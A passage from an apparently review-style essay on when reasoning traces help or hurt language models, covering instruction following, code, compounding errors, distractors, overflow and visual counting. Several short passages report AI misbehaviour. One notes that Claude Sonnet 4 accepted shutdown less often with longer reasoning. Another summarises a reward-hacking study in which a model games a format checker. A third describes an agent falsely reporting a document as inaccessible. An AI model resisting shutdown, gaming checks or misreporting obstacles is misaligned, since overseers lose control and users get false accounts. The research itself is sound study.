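3. Let the model write its full response, and check whether it now obeys the instruction.

The saved values came from the run with reasoning off for precision flips and from the run with reasoning on for planning flips. The table shows how often replacing values in the attention component restored the correct result, averaged over all layers.

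| Model | Planning flips restored | Precision flips restored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.4% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 43.5% |

According to the paper, this suggests that the information needed for exact form is often already present once the model has read the prompt, whereas planning depends more on the reasoning trace. The comparison is uneven, since the 59 planning flips and 156 precision flips are different kinds of failure and the values moved in opposite directions.

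A more basic problem is that the values the experiment copied should have been the same in both modes, apart from tiny rounding differences, so replacing them should have had almost no effect. Qwen3's two modes differ only in the empty reasoning block that ends the prompt when reasoning is off, and a transformer of this type computes each token's values only from that token and earlier ones.

If so, the restored answers came from rounding or some other difference between the original runs and the new ones. That would explain why it hardly mattered which values the experiment replaced. The results for the two main components of a layer differed by at most 1.2 points, and the gap between precision and planning changed little from the first layers to the last. The obvious control is to rerun the failing mode without replacing any values.

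On this reading, the experiment provides little evidence about where the model handles each kind of instruction, but it suggests that many flips are fragile. Among the precision flips, 52% were restored by at least one replacement, as were 31% of the planning flips. Many of the prompts that the model seemed to fail because of reasoning may have been borderline cases that a trivial change could push either way.

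### Fewer reasoning failures, more confusion in code

Programming shows a similar trade-off between solving the problem and producing the required form. In *IndustryCode*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 125 industrial programming problems, divided into 579 smaller ones, in fields such as finance and aerospace. They sorted the errors of one model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.6, by type. The first two columns are their figures, and the last two rescale each column to add up to 100%.

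| Type of error | Off | On | Off, rescaled | On, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning failure | 11.8% | 0.8% | 27% | 1% |
| Context confusion | 1.9% | 29.2% | 4% | 35% |
| Misreading the problem | 15.0% | 30.4% | 35% | 36% |
| Syntax error | 4.4% | 9.4% | 10% | 11% |
| Hallucination | 8.7% | 12.4% | 20% | 15% |
| Cut-off answer | 1.2% | 1.9% | 3% | 2% |
| Total | 43.0% | 84.1% | | |

We can't safely conclude from the original percentages that misreadings doubled, because it is unclear what they are percentages of. Neither column adds up to 100%, so they can't be shares of each mode's failures. They don't fit as shares of all the smaller problems either. Averaged over four programming languages, Doubao-1.6 failed about 76% of those problems with reasoning off and 72% with it on, so the first column's total is too low and the second's is too high. Some answers may have received several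 labels, or the two columns may be percentages of different totals.

The rescaled figures avoid part of this problem. In them, reasoning failures almost vanish and are largely replaced by context confusion, in which explanatory text ends up in the code, while misreading the problem stays at about the same share. One C++ program, for example, began with a plain-English description of a vegetation index outside any comment, so it could not compile. Zeng and colleagues attribute such errors to the long trace interfering with the switch to strict code, but they did not test that explanation. They also describe the reasoning version of Doubao-1.6 both as a mode and as a variant, so its weights may differ from those of the non-reasoning version.

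The effect of reasoning on accuracy also varies by programming language. With reasoning, Doubao-1.6 rose from 38.4% to 44.5% on Python and from 12.9% to 17.3% on C++, but fell from 46.4% to 15.7% on MATLAB. Its average across languages still rose by 3.3 points, entirely because of Stata, a statistics language with only three of the 125 main problems. Of the six models tested with and without reasoning, four gained an average of 4.7 points and two lost 6.6 and 9.2, for an average gain of about half a point.

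### Attention to the instruction

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers the best-known proposal for why a reasoning trace could make a model miss an instruction. It argues that reasoning draws attention away from the instruction. The experiments mostly used step-by-step prompts instead of a built-in reasoning mode. On IFEval, the prompt lowered accuracy in 13 of 14 models, with Llama-3-8B falling from 75.2% to 59.0%. Every model also scored lower on ComplexBench, which combines several dependent instructions in one request. The conference version extends the finding to more than 20 models.

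Built-in reasoning lowered scores less than prompting for reasoning did. With its own thinking mode on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.6% to 90.2% on IFEval and from 69.8% to 69.0% on ComplexBench. Part of the larger loss from prompting may come from the scoring. In one of the paper's examples, an Italian haiku follows all three instructions, but the answer fails because the visible reasoning above it contains commas.

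To measure attention to instructions, Li, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that state an instruction. They averaged the attention from the answer's tokens to those words across all the attention heads in a layer, then compared the averages with and without reasoning. In most cases attention was lower with reasoning. In the two small models they plotted, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, it generally fell further when reasoning had made the answer worse.

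Some fall in attention to the prompt is almost inevitable, because the attention a token gives to all earlier text adds up to a fixed total, and several hundred tokens of reasoning leave less for the prompt. The trace may also restate the instruction, and the model can then draw on that copy, which the measure doesn't count. The difference between answers that broke the instruction and answers that followed it is more informative, but it is still a correlation. In every model, the correlation between a trace's length and its effect on the score stayed between −0.18 and +0.15. If diluted attention were the only cause of the lower scores, longer traces should do more harm.

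The paper's examples also don't fit a simple division between planning and precision. With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended a letter with an exact phrase and correctly omitted the final full stop it had added with reasoning off. In other cases, reasoning made models exceed word limits. From Senthil Kumar's groups, we would expect the opposite for both kinds of instruction. Selected examples can't show how often each result occurs, but they suggest that reasoning affects the same type of instruction differently in different models.

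### Remedies, and the option of not reasoning

Li, Yu and colleagues tested four remedies. The first put a few corrected examples in the prompt, which helped some models but cut Llama-3.2-1B's score from 40.7% to 13.1%. The second, self-reflection, had the model check its answer and revise it if necessary. The third prompted the model to judge whether a request needed reasoning, and models classified too many requests as needing it. The fourth trained a separate classifier for each model to make that decision, using half of the test items for training and half for evaluation.

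These are the IFEval scores for five of the models, in percent:

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step | With self-reflection | With classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 88.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 74.3 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 34.9 | 47.5 |

The paper recommends the classifier as the most consistent remedy because it nearly always improves on step-by-step prompting. But the classifier scored higher than simply asking for a direct answer in only three of the 13 models whose scores the paper lists. Self-reflection scored higher than direct answers in seven, but it requires a second run to review the first answer, and the direct answers were not reviewed.

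*Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) later proposed keeping the reasoning and adding "bridge" instructions that make the original ones more prominent and easier to reconcile. Violations fell by 39% compared with ordinary prompting.

### Training for mathematics

Some of the loss may arise during the training that teaches a model to reason, before anyone switches reasoning on. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* by testing 23 reasoning models on MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems that each carry one to three instructions about the answer's form. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on 50.7% of the problems.

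They then trained four base models on mathematics in several ways. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | All instructions obeyed | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Worked traces | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| Worked traces, then rewards for correct answers | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Rewards for correct answers only | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| Rewards for correct answers and for using the reasoning markers | 14.52% | 24.80% |

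Every method improved mathematics but weakened instruction following, though a small reward for using the right markers preserved most of the models' ability to follow instructions. The other three base models started at about 10% and lost around 2 points or less, at most nine problems out of 420. The experiment therefore supports the view that narrow training weakens instruction following, but the models tested were already poor at it. The gaps are larger between finished models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed 90.4% of IFEval prompts, and a reasoning model trained from it passed 78.7%.

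Fu and colleagues found that answers with longer traces obeyed fewer instructions, but harder problems also lead to longer traces, so the effect of length is again hard to interpret. Qwen3-32B obeyed all the instructions on 73% of school-level problems and on 18% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They tested length more directly by varying the limit on response length while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model obeyed all the instructions on 19.1% of the problems and scored 28.7% in mathematics. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it obeyed all the instructions on only 14.3% of the problems but scored 39.8% in mathematics.

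Their most useful experiment repeated the instruction at the end of the trace, just before the answer. Instruction following in Qwen3-32B rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The experiment changed the distance between the instruction and the answer instead of only observing attention, and the result supports the idea that this distance matters. But repeating an instruction also emphasizes it. The drop in correct solutions might come from that emphasis or from interrupting the model, since the method also made it continue a trace it was about to finish.

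### Tests that also judge the content

A program that checks for commas or counts words doesn't measure the quality of an answer, so a worse answer may get a higher score. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, using IFBench, a successor to IFEval. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked to include exactly five numbers in its answer to a question, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". It got full marks for obeying the instruction, but judges gave the content 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 when the same request came without the instruction.

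Reasoning helped on tests that score an answer against a list of criteria, including its content. Yoon and colleagues report scores on three such tests for Qwen3-1.7B, the model that lost most on IFEval, and all nine scores were higher with reasoning than without it. On ComplexBench, the score for meaning rose from 53.6 to 60.1, while the score for format rose from 50.7 to 51.5, about as much as repeated runs varied. This is consistent with reasoning improving content more than form, but it shows no loss in form. Yoon and colleagues used the developer's recommended decoding settings, while Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding, which may account for some of the IFEval loss.

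Other studies find clearer benefits. *CIFE* (2025) reports that reasoning versions of several models follow requirements for code better than their non-reasoning counterparts. In *The Format Tax* (2026), asking for structured output made open models worse at reasoning and writing. Extended thinking recovered most of the lost accuracy, probably because the model can solve the problem freely in the reasoning trace and format the answer afterwards. Recent closed models lost little or no accuracy to begin with.

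Reasoning can also make a model follow an instruction that it should question. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Most of the important work on these topics appeared at conferences, and the models had no search tool. The prompt required every field to be filled in and allowed no explanation, so a model had no way to indicate that it could not recall enough suitable articles.

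With little or no reasoning, 74.8% of GPT-5.2's suggestions and 66.0% of Gemini's were real papers that had not appeared in a journal. With more reasoning, these violations fell to 13.2% and 26.0%, but 11% to 13% of the suggestions were now real papers with altered details, such as a conference paper credited to a journal, and another 11% to 12% did not exist. By these figures, more than 60% of GPT-5.2's suggestions had none of these three errors with more reasoning, compared with at most about a quarter with little or none. Much of the improvement was therefore real. On a scale from 0 to 2, reference accuracy rose slightly for GPT-5.2, from 1.48 to 1.56, and fell for Gemini, from 1.57 to 1.37. A test that checked only for journal articles would have shown a large gain for both models.

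## How longer reasoning adds errors

In instruction following, the length of a reasoning trace was a poor predictor of whether reasoning helped. Length matters more on tasks with many dependent steps, where a longer trace can cause failure because small mistakes accumulate, irrelevant material dominates the reasoning, the trace uses up the token limit, or the model reasons about an action instead of taking it.

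### Small mistakes over many steps

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the answer. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance drops below 50% at 69 steps. The model would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time to have a 90% chance of completing all 100 without a mistake.

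Self-correction can improve these odds or worsen them. Let *e* be the chance of a mistake at each step, *c* the share of mistakes that the model later repairs, and *f* the chance that it wrongly revises a correct step. Over *n* steps,

chance of success = (1 − *e*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *e*)*f*)ⁿ

With *e* at 1% and *n* at 100, this gives:

| Mistakes repaired | Correct steps spoiled | Chance of success |
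|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37% |
| 50% | None | 61% |
| 90% | None | 90% |
| 90% | 1% | 33% |

A model that repairs nine mistakes in ten does very well if it never changes a correct step. If it also breaks one correct step in a hundred, it does slightly worse than a model that never checks its work. The formula underestimates accuracy on many real tasks, because a model can make a mistake that doesn't affect the answer, or guess correctly between two options after faulty reasoning.

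### Correct answers that the model abandons

A model that keeps reasoning can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces at every line break, added a phrase that forced the model to answer, and recorded the first cut that gave the right answer. They tested mainly small models that accept images. On 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice questions, the model gave the right answer at an earlier cut but finished with a wrong one. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average.

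A user could not stop at that point, because finding it requires the answer key. The method also counts lucky guesses. A model that guessed afresh among four options at each of ten cuts would be right at least once 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that free-form questions show more losses even though they leave less room for luck. This is reasonable, although the largest losses they found were also on the hardest tests. Despite these losses, the models usually scored higher with their full traces than with none.

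*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reduces the role of luck by sampling 16 answers at each stopping point. The six open models it tested lost between 5.6 and 13.4 points of accuracy by reasoning past their best stopping point. These figures still exaggerate the loss somewhat, because the best point was chosen after the results were known. Most late reasoning steps didn't change accuracy, but those that did increasingly lowered it.

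Some of these reversals look like failed self-correction. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) classified 67.5% of the changes from right to wrong on mathematics and science questions as apparently genuine reconsideration. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites earlier research in which models lengthened their traces mainly by revising their own reasoning. If so, a longer trace would give the model more chances both to fix mistakes and to spoil correct steps.

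### Does the error rate grow?

The simple calculation assumes that step 90 is as reliable as step 1. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that later steps are less reliable. They gave twelve models puzzles that require turning one ordering of a list into another by swapping adjacent items. The shortest solutions ranged from 1 to 60 swaps.

GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps. With a constant error rate, that would imply about 47% at 30 swaps and 29% at 50. It actually solved 34% at 30 and fewer than 10% beyond 50. Guo and colleagues fitted an error rate that rises with each step *d*:

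error at step *d* = 0.02 + 0.001*d*

The chance of completing *m* steps without a mistake is then at most exp(−0.02*m* − 0.0005*m*(*m* + 1)), which falls to 50% at about 22 steps. Across the twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 steps. By the same formula, GPT-4o's limit for 95% reliability is between two and three steps.

The error rate may also rise because the model has to find a solution as well as carry it out, and puzzles with longer solutions are harder to search. The paper instead attributes the rise to attention spreading more thinly as the trace grows. The spread it measured accounts for only about 11% of the required increase in errors, and it attributes the rest to a change it did not measure.

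The paper also states that extended reasoning causes the failures, but its experiments don't establish this. None of them switched reasoning off. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised scores by only 0.6 to 1.2 points, and models trained for long reasoning had higher step limits than GPT-4o, at 29 steps for DeepSeek-R1 and 31 for o3-mini. The results show that long tasks are hard, but not that the models would have solved more of them with shorter reasoning.

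### Short proofs and long proofs

A more direct test compares models that write out their steps with models that don't. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (*Boule or Baguette?*, 2026) built a set of more than 23 million logic statements, each with a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They fine-tuned (trained further) open models to judge whether a statement is true. They trained one version of each model to write the proof before its verdict, and the other to give only the verdict. The training statements had proofs no longer than the median, and the test statements had longer proofs.

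The title refers to the shape of the task. A "boule", or round loaf, is a broad, shallow family with many different statements and fairly short proofs. A "baguette" is a narrow, deep family with less variety and longer proofs. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts from 32-billion-parameter models, except for the pigeonhole family, where the largest model had 7 billion parameters.

| Family | Verdict only | Proof first | Proof first, never reached a verdict |
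|---|---|---|---|
| All logical statements up to a certain size (broad) | 78.6 | 88.3 | 2.3 |
| Statements using only "if … then" (broad) | 34.8 | 76.4 | 1.9 |
| Whether an item is on a list (narrow) | 100.0 | 96.6 | 3.0 |
| Whether pigeons must share a hole (narrow, very deep) | 83.4 | 36.6 | 49.4 |

Traces helped on both broad families and hurt on both narrow ones, by nearly 50 points for the pigeonhole statements. Counting true and false statements equally changes the size of these effects but not their direction. In the "if … then" family, 99% of the training statements were true and 86% of the test statements were false, so a model that had learned to answer "true" did badly. Equal weighting cuts the 42-point gain there to between 7 and 11 points, but the pigeonhole loss is still at least 31 points.

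These results seem to conflict with the theory that deep problems are the ones that need written steps, partly because a question with a long proof isn't always hard. Checking whether an item is on a list takes many lines in Lean, but a transformer can compare the item with the whole list in one pass.

Much of the pigeonhole loss also comes from proofs that never finish. About half the attempts produced no verdict, and roughly 72% of the rest were correct. The setup made this failure more likely, because pigeonhole examples average nearly 20,000 tokens, the test used the longer ones, and the limit was about 32,000. Some correct proofs may not have fitted. Greedy decoding may have contributed too, since it can cause repetition. The training proofs were also made longer by dead ends followed by a return to an earlier step. These were included because earlier research had found that such examples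 of self-correction help models prove theorems.

Tong and colleagues checked 100 traces per family from a 7-billion-parameter model and found that many correct verdicts followed faulty proofs. In the "if … then" family, 59 verdicts were correct, but only 23 of those had a correct trace. Compounding errors therefore make the proof wrong more often than the answer, at least when the answer is only true or false.

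The researchers also analysed a simpler task mathematically, using a one-layer transformer that decides whether two symbols belong to the same chain. The trace lists every symbol in one symbol's chain, and the model checks whether the other symbol is on the list. As the list grows, a single match contributes less of the total signal. For a list of length *L* and a network that represents each token with *H* numbers, the statistical difference between a match and no match is at most proportional to √*H* / *L*. To handle chains twice as long, the network must therefore be about four times as wide, whereas a model that answers directly needs only twice the width. But as the number of chains grows, the direct model, unlike the model with a trace, gets worse at judging symbols further apart than those in its training. Tong and colleagues don't claim that this analysis explains the errors of the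 larger models, whose main problem was failing to stop.

The study is weaker evidence about commercial reasoning models. Its models copied fixed formal proofs, while developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful reasoning traces. A model trained that way might learn a shorter way to solve a pigeonhole problem, such as counting the holes.

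### Irrelevant details

A reasoning trace can go wrong even without a long chain of dependent steps if the model keeps returning to irrelevant details. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to provoke this. One task gives the model the sentence "You have an apple and an orange", adds mathematical statements or Python code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Another asks for a student's grade based on details such as study time, sleep and stress, and a third uses logic puzzles that require matching people to their properties.

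The researchers varied length in two ways. For forced length, they asked the model to use a certain amount of reasoning. For natural length, they asked each question five times without mentioning length and ranked the answers from shortest trace to longest. This is how accuracy changed as traces grew in three of the nine models:

| Task | Length | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
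| Counting, with mathematics added | Forced | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Stable | No marked fall |
| | Natural | Similar fall | Slight fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Counting, with code added | Forced | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Rose | No clear change |
| | Natural | Smaller fall | Rose with one distractor, otherwise noisy | Stable |
| Predicting grades | Forced | Fell | No clear change | Fell |
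| | Natural | No clear trend | No clear trend | No clear trend |
| Logic puzzles | Forced | Rose, fell, then recovered | Noisy, but rose on the largest puzzles | Fell |
| | Natural | Fell | Fell | Fell |

The forced-length results are better evidence that reasoning itself does harm. For Claude Opus 4, the forced-length series starts with reasoning switched off, so the losses on the counting tasks come from comparing the same weights with and without reasoning. The natural-length results are harder to interpret. A commenter on the LessWrong summary of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* objected that "confusion causes both length and errors". When a model gets stuck, it writes more and is also more likely to be wrong. DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% fits that objection well, because it did not appear when the researchers set the length.

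The reasoning traces suggest that models reached wrong counts in two ways. Claude and DeepSeek models tried to use every detail in the prompt, sometimes considering the simple answer before returning to the distractors. OpenAI's o3 handled distractors better but was misled by familiar wording. One question described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the well-known birthday problem and began a complicated calculation, although the answer was one. Adding distractors to such questions raised o3's accuracy, apparently by making the famous problem harder to recognise.

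In the grades task, study time had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress. When given 8 or 16 example students with their actual grades, all the models became more accurate, and most no longer lost accuracy as they reasoned longer. The examples showed which details mattered, so the models no longer had to rely on what seemed plausible.

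Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where reasoning hurts, so their results don't show how common such tasks are. On four ordinary arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant sentences added, the models stayed accurate as they reasoned longer. Most of the team's questionnaires about AI risk showed no clear trend. In one exception, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being shut down fell from 60% to 47% as the model reasoned longer.

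*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distractors to eleven existing tests. The most damaging were passages written to resemble the question without helping to answer it, which cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. Its score on one test of combining facts from several documents fell from 84% to 33%, while its score on competition mathematics fell only from 87.7% to 83.2%. With distractors present, accuracy was lower when reasoning traces were longer on every test examined; without them, the pattern was mixed. These comparisons don't separate the effects of length and confusion either. Rewarding a small model during training for picking out the helpful material in its trace raised its average with the misleading passages from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding correct answers alone raised it to 31.5.

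Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Late-2026 results on other tasks mostly show gains from more reasoning. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) raised reasoning effort on 38 physics tasks and found steep gains for the Claude 5.5 models but none for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Exstill* (2026) cites DeepSeek's report that raising effort lifts DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many tokens. On visual puzzles, *TuringSpace* (2026) found gains in three models and almost no change in a fourth. These results suggest that newer models use long traces better, but none of the tests was built around distractors, so they don't show that the weakness is gone.

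### Three levels of difficulty

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, proposed that the effect of reasoning depends on how hard the problem is. They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. On easy puzzles, models without extended reasoning matched or outperformed reasoning models. On medium puzzles, reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, both kinds scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the reasoning models wrote shorter traces, even though they had tokens left.

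In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen objected to the results on hard puzzles. A tower of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, so even at five tokens per move, the list would need more than 160,000 tokens, far above the 64,000-token limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain rules, had no solution, but the scoring still counted them as failures. When Lawsen instead asked models for a program that prints the moves, they succeeded on the 15-disk tower.

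Lawsen's objection undermines the scores on the largest puzzles but doesn't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on could solve a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river crossing that takes 11. Writing a program also tests a different skill, since the computer then carries out the moves. Compounding errors can explain much of the collapse on the towers. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake only 36% of the time.

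The result for easy puzzles doesn't depend on output limits. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models often reached the correct solution to these puzzles early and then explored wrong ones. Caldarella and colleagues later observed something similar.

### Traces that never reach an answer

Overflow is the easiest of these failures to identify, because the answer is missing. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) measured it in seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of programming tasks. Each model had 32,000 tokens for its trace and answer together.

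Most models rarely overflowed on short, simple functions, but several used up the limit on more than half of their attempts at competition problems. Some models also overflowed often even with short functions when they had to work out which input would return a given result. In the Qwen3 family, overflow became much rarer as models grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters.

Twist and colleagues found repetition in 94% of the overflowing traces. They counted a trace as a loop only if its ending repeated at least three times and the repeated part covered at least 2,000 characters. Among traces that passed 16,000 tokens but still led to an answer, 99% had no loop, so a long trace does not necessarily fail. These models used greedy decoding, so the overflow rates may be lower with random sampling.

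The same models also answered with reasoning off. On the two sets of competition problems, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score by 25 and 30 points. On the short questions about what code does, the Qwen3 models gained 34 points on average. Several models that often overflowed gained little from reasoning or did better without it, partly because an unfinished trace always counts as wrong.

To separate bad reasoning from missing answers, the researchers let each model reason up to a set point, then inserted the marker that ends the trace and made it answer. For one NVIDIA model trained on code, this raised the average score by almost 20 points over unrestricted reasoning, so a large part of its apparent loss from reasoning came from failing to stop. Another NVIDIA model did best with no reasoning, so failing to stop can't explain its whole loss. The researchers chose the best stopping point for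 each model after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably gain less.

Asking for shorter reasoning was less reliable. A prompt to consider only a few key points, such as inputs and edge cases, reduced Qwen3-8B's overflow rate from 21.4% to 3.6% with little change in accuracy. But that prompt and another prompt for brevity lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, which rarely overflowed, by 17 to 19 points. Telling models to use at most 8,000 tokens had little effect on most models' trace length.

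### Reasoning instead of acting

An AI agent, a model that works with tools, can fail by reasoning about what a tool would return instead of calling the tool. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed this in a system where one copy of Qwen3-8B planned the work and passed tasks to others that searched the web, ran code or read files.

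They describe three ways in which switching on the planner's reasoning turned a correct result into a wrong one:

- The planner tried to solve a computational problem inside its trace and gave a confident wrong answer. With reasoning off, it had run code and got the problem right.
- It formed a strong belief about part of the question and searched for confirmation. A neutral query had found the answer.
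- It decided that an online document was inaccessible and said so, without trying to retrieve it.

These are selected cases, and the paper doesn't report how often they occur. Overall, the planner's reasoning helped on four of the five tests:

| Test | Planner's reasoning off | Planner's reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (tasks that need tools) | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 42.4% | 58.6% |
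| AIME (competition mathematics) | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| MuSiQue (facts from several documents) | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The fall on Humanity's Last Exam is one question out of 200. Reasoning also cut the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1. On AIME it cut them to zero while the score nearly tripled, so a fall in tool use is not by itself a sign of failure. In another case, the planner called a nonexistent video tool 15 times with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it detected the problem and found the answer by searching the web.

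Skipping a tool is likely to lower accuracy most on tasks that require many exact steps. On Guo and colleagues' ordering puzzles with solutions longer than 20 swaps, the twelve models solved 17% to 42% by reasoning alone and 76% to 94% when they could call a program that searches for the solution. The remaining failures with the program came from mistakes in passing it the puzzle or copying its result.

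## Seeing, counting and judging grammar

A reasoning trace consists of words, so it can carry forward only what the model can write down. This suggests that reasoning should help when the necessary steps can be put into words, as in arithmetic, but add little or do harm when the answer depends on seeing something correctly or on knowledge that the model can use but can't easily state. Psychologists have described a similar pattern in people.

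A reasoning trace would add little if the model never put the missing information into words. It would do harm if the model could already reach the answer without writing out its steps, but followed a less accurate written procedure instead.

The hypothesis is easy to fit to results after the fact, because most tasks that gain from reasoning have some step a person could describe. A stricter test uses tasks where we can say beforehand whether a written procedure exists.

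### Questions about objects made of blocks

A 2026 benchmark of thirteen visual tasks includes several with an obvious written procedure. Most of them show an object made of 10 to 15 connected blocks, seen from two opposite sides. Twelve open models answered every question with and without reasoning, which was limited to 1,024 tokens. The table gives their average percent accuracy on nine of the tasks. On the other four, reasoning changed the average by 3 points or less.

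| Task | Off | On | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the different colours | 27.1 | 41.0 | +13.9 |
| Decide whether the object fits in a container | 58.8 | 72.6 | +13.8 |
| Decide whether any column exceeds a given height | 70.2 | 72.9 | +2.8 |
| Count the blocks of every colour | 0.7 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| Name the most common colours | 14.0 | 13.6 | −0.4 |
| Pick the flat projection that doesn't match | 43.1 | 41.8 | −1.3 |
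| Judge whether the silhouette is symmetrical | 58.2 | 55.4 | −2.9 |
| Count the visible floors | 55.8 | 48.4 | −7.4 |
| Count all the blocks (volume) | 29.2 | 20.2 | −8.9 |

Across all thirteen tasks, the average rose by only 0.9 points, which hides gains of nearly 14 points and losses of nearly 9.

The comparison changed the prompt as well as the reasoning setting. With reasoning on, the prompt told the model how to break the task into steps, while the prompt for direct answers was short. Some of the gain in counting colours may therefore come from better instructions, and some of the loss in counting blocks from instructions that didn't suit the task. Both changes push the model towards a written procedure, so the results are still relevant to the hypothesis, but they don't show the effect of turning on reasoning alone.

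Some falls in the table don't mean that a model lost an ability. On the silhouette task, always answering "no" scores 58.0%, almost exactly the models' average without reasoning. With reasoning on, the models said "yes" more often and their accuracy fell, but a measure that gives equal weight to both answers rose slightly.

A further experiment varied the reasoning budget for two of the larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. These are their average scores:

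| Reasoning budget in tokens | 0 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the different colours | 49.0 | 56.7 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Count all the blocks | 37.4 | 20.7 | 20.3 | 19.8 |
| Pick the wrong projection | 51.5 | 49.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |

The block-counting score fell with the first 1,024 tokens of reasoning, which is probably also where the prompt changed, and longer reasoning made almost no further difference. The projection task is better evidence against long traces, because its score fell by another 3.8 points between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, when the prompt presumably stayed the same.

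Counting blocks does not fit the simple form of the hypothesis. A person could easily describe a procedure for it, such as counting the blocks in each layer and adding the totals. Yet the models did worse when they reasoned, so for reasoning to help, the model must also be able to carry out each step accurately.

One of the benchmark's consistency checks suggests why the models lost accuracy. With reasoning off, the twelve models gave the correct total number of coloured objects 31.8% of the time when asked for it directly. Adding up their separate counts for each colour gave the correct total only 3.8% of the time. The models evidently had a much more accurate way to estimate the total that did not depend on counting each colour. A reasoning trace that counts colour by colour would replace that estimate with a less accurate sum.

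### From the image into words

The benchmark's researchers read 65 traces by hand and labelled notable passages. For one question per task, they took traces from four commercial models and the open model that did best on that task, for a total of seven models. Of the 44 traces that ended in a wrong answer, 42 contained a misreading of the image. Correct image descriptions appeared in 16 of the 21 traces that ended in a right answer and in only three of the others. In one misreading, Qwen3.5-27B described a gold cube as yellow while listing colours. The open models often repeated earlier steps instead of looking for new evidence in the image, and many of their traces used up the budget.

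This differs from compounding error, because a single misreading at the start can make the answer wrong even if every later step is valid. The audit was small, though, and for the commercial models the researchers mostly had summaries of the reasoning instead of full traces. Also, a misreading in a trace that ends in a wrong answer may not have caused the error.

Stronger evidence comes from the task of counting the blocks of every colour, where an answer passes only if every count is right. People passed 93.3% of the time, while the best model in either mode reached 7.2%. Organising a long answer isn't the main difficulty, because asking about one colour at a time barely helped. With reasoning off, the models correctly counted 32.5% of the colours present when they gave all the counts together, and 33.2% when they answered a separate question for each colour.

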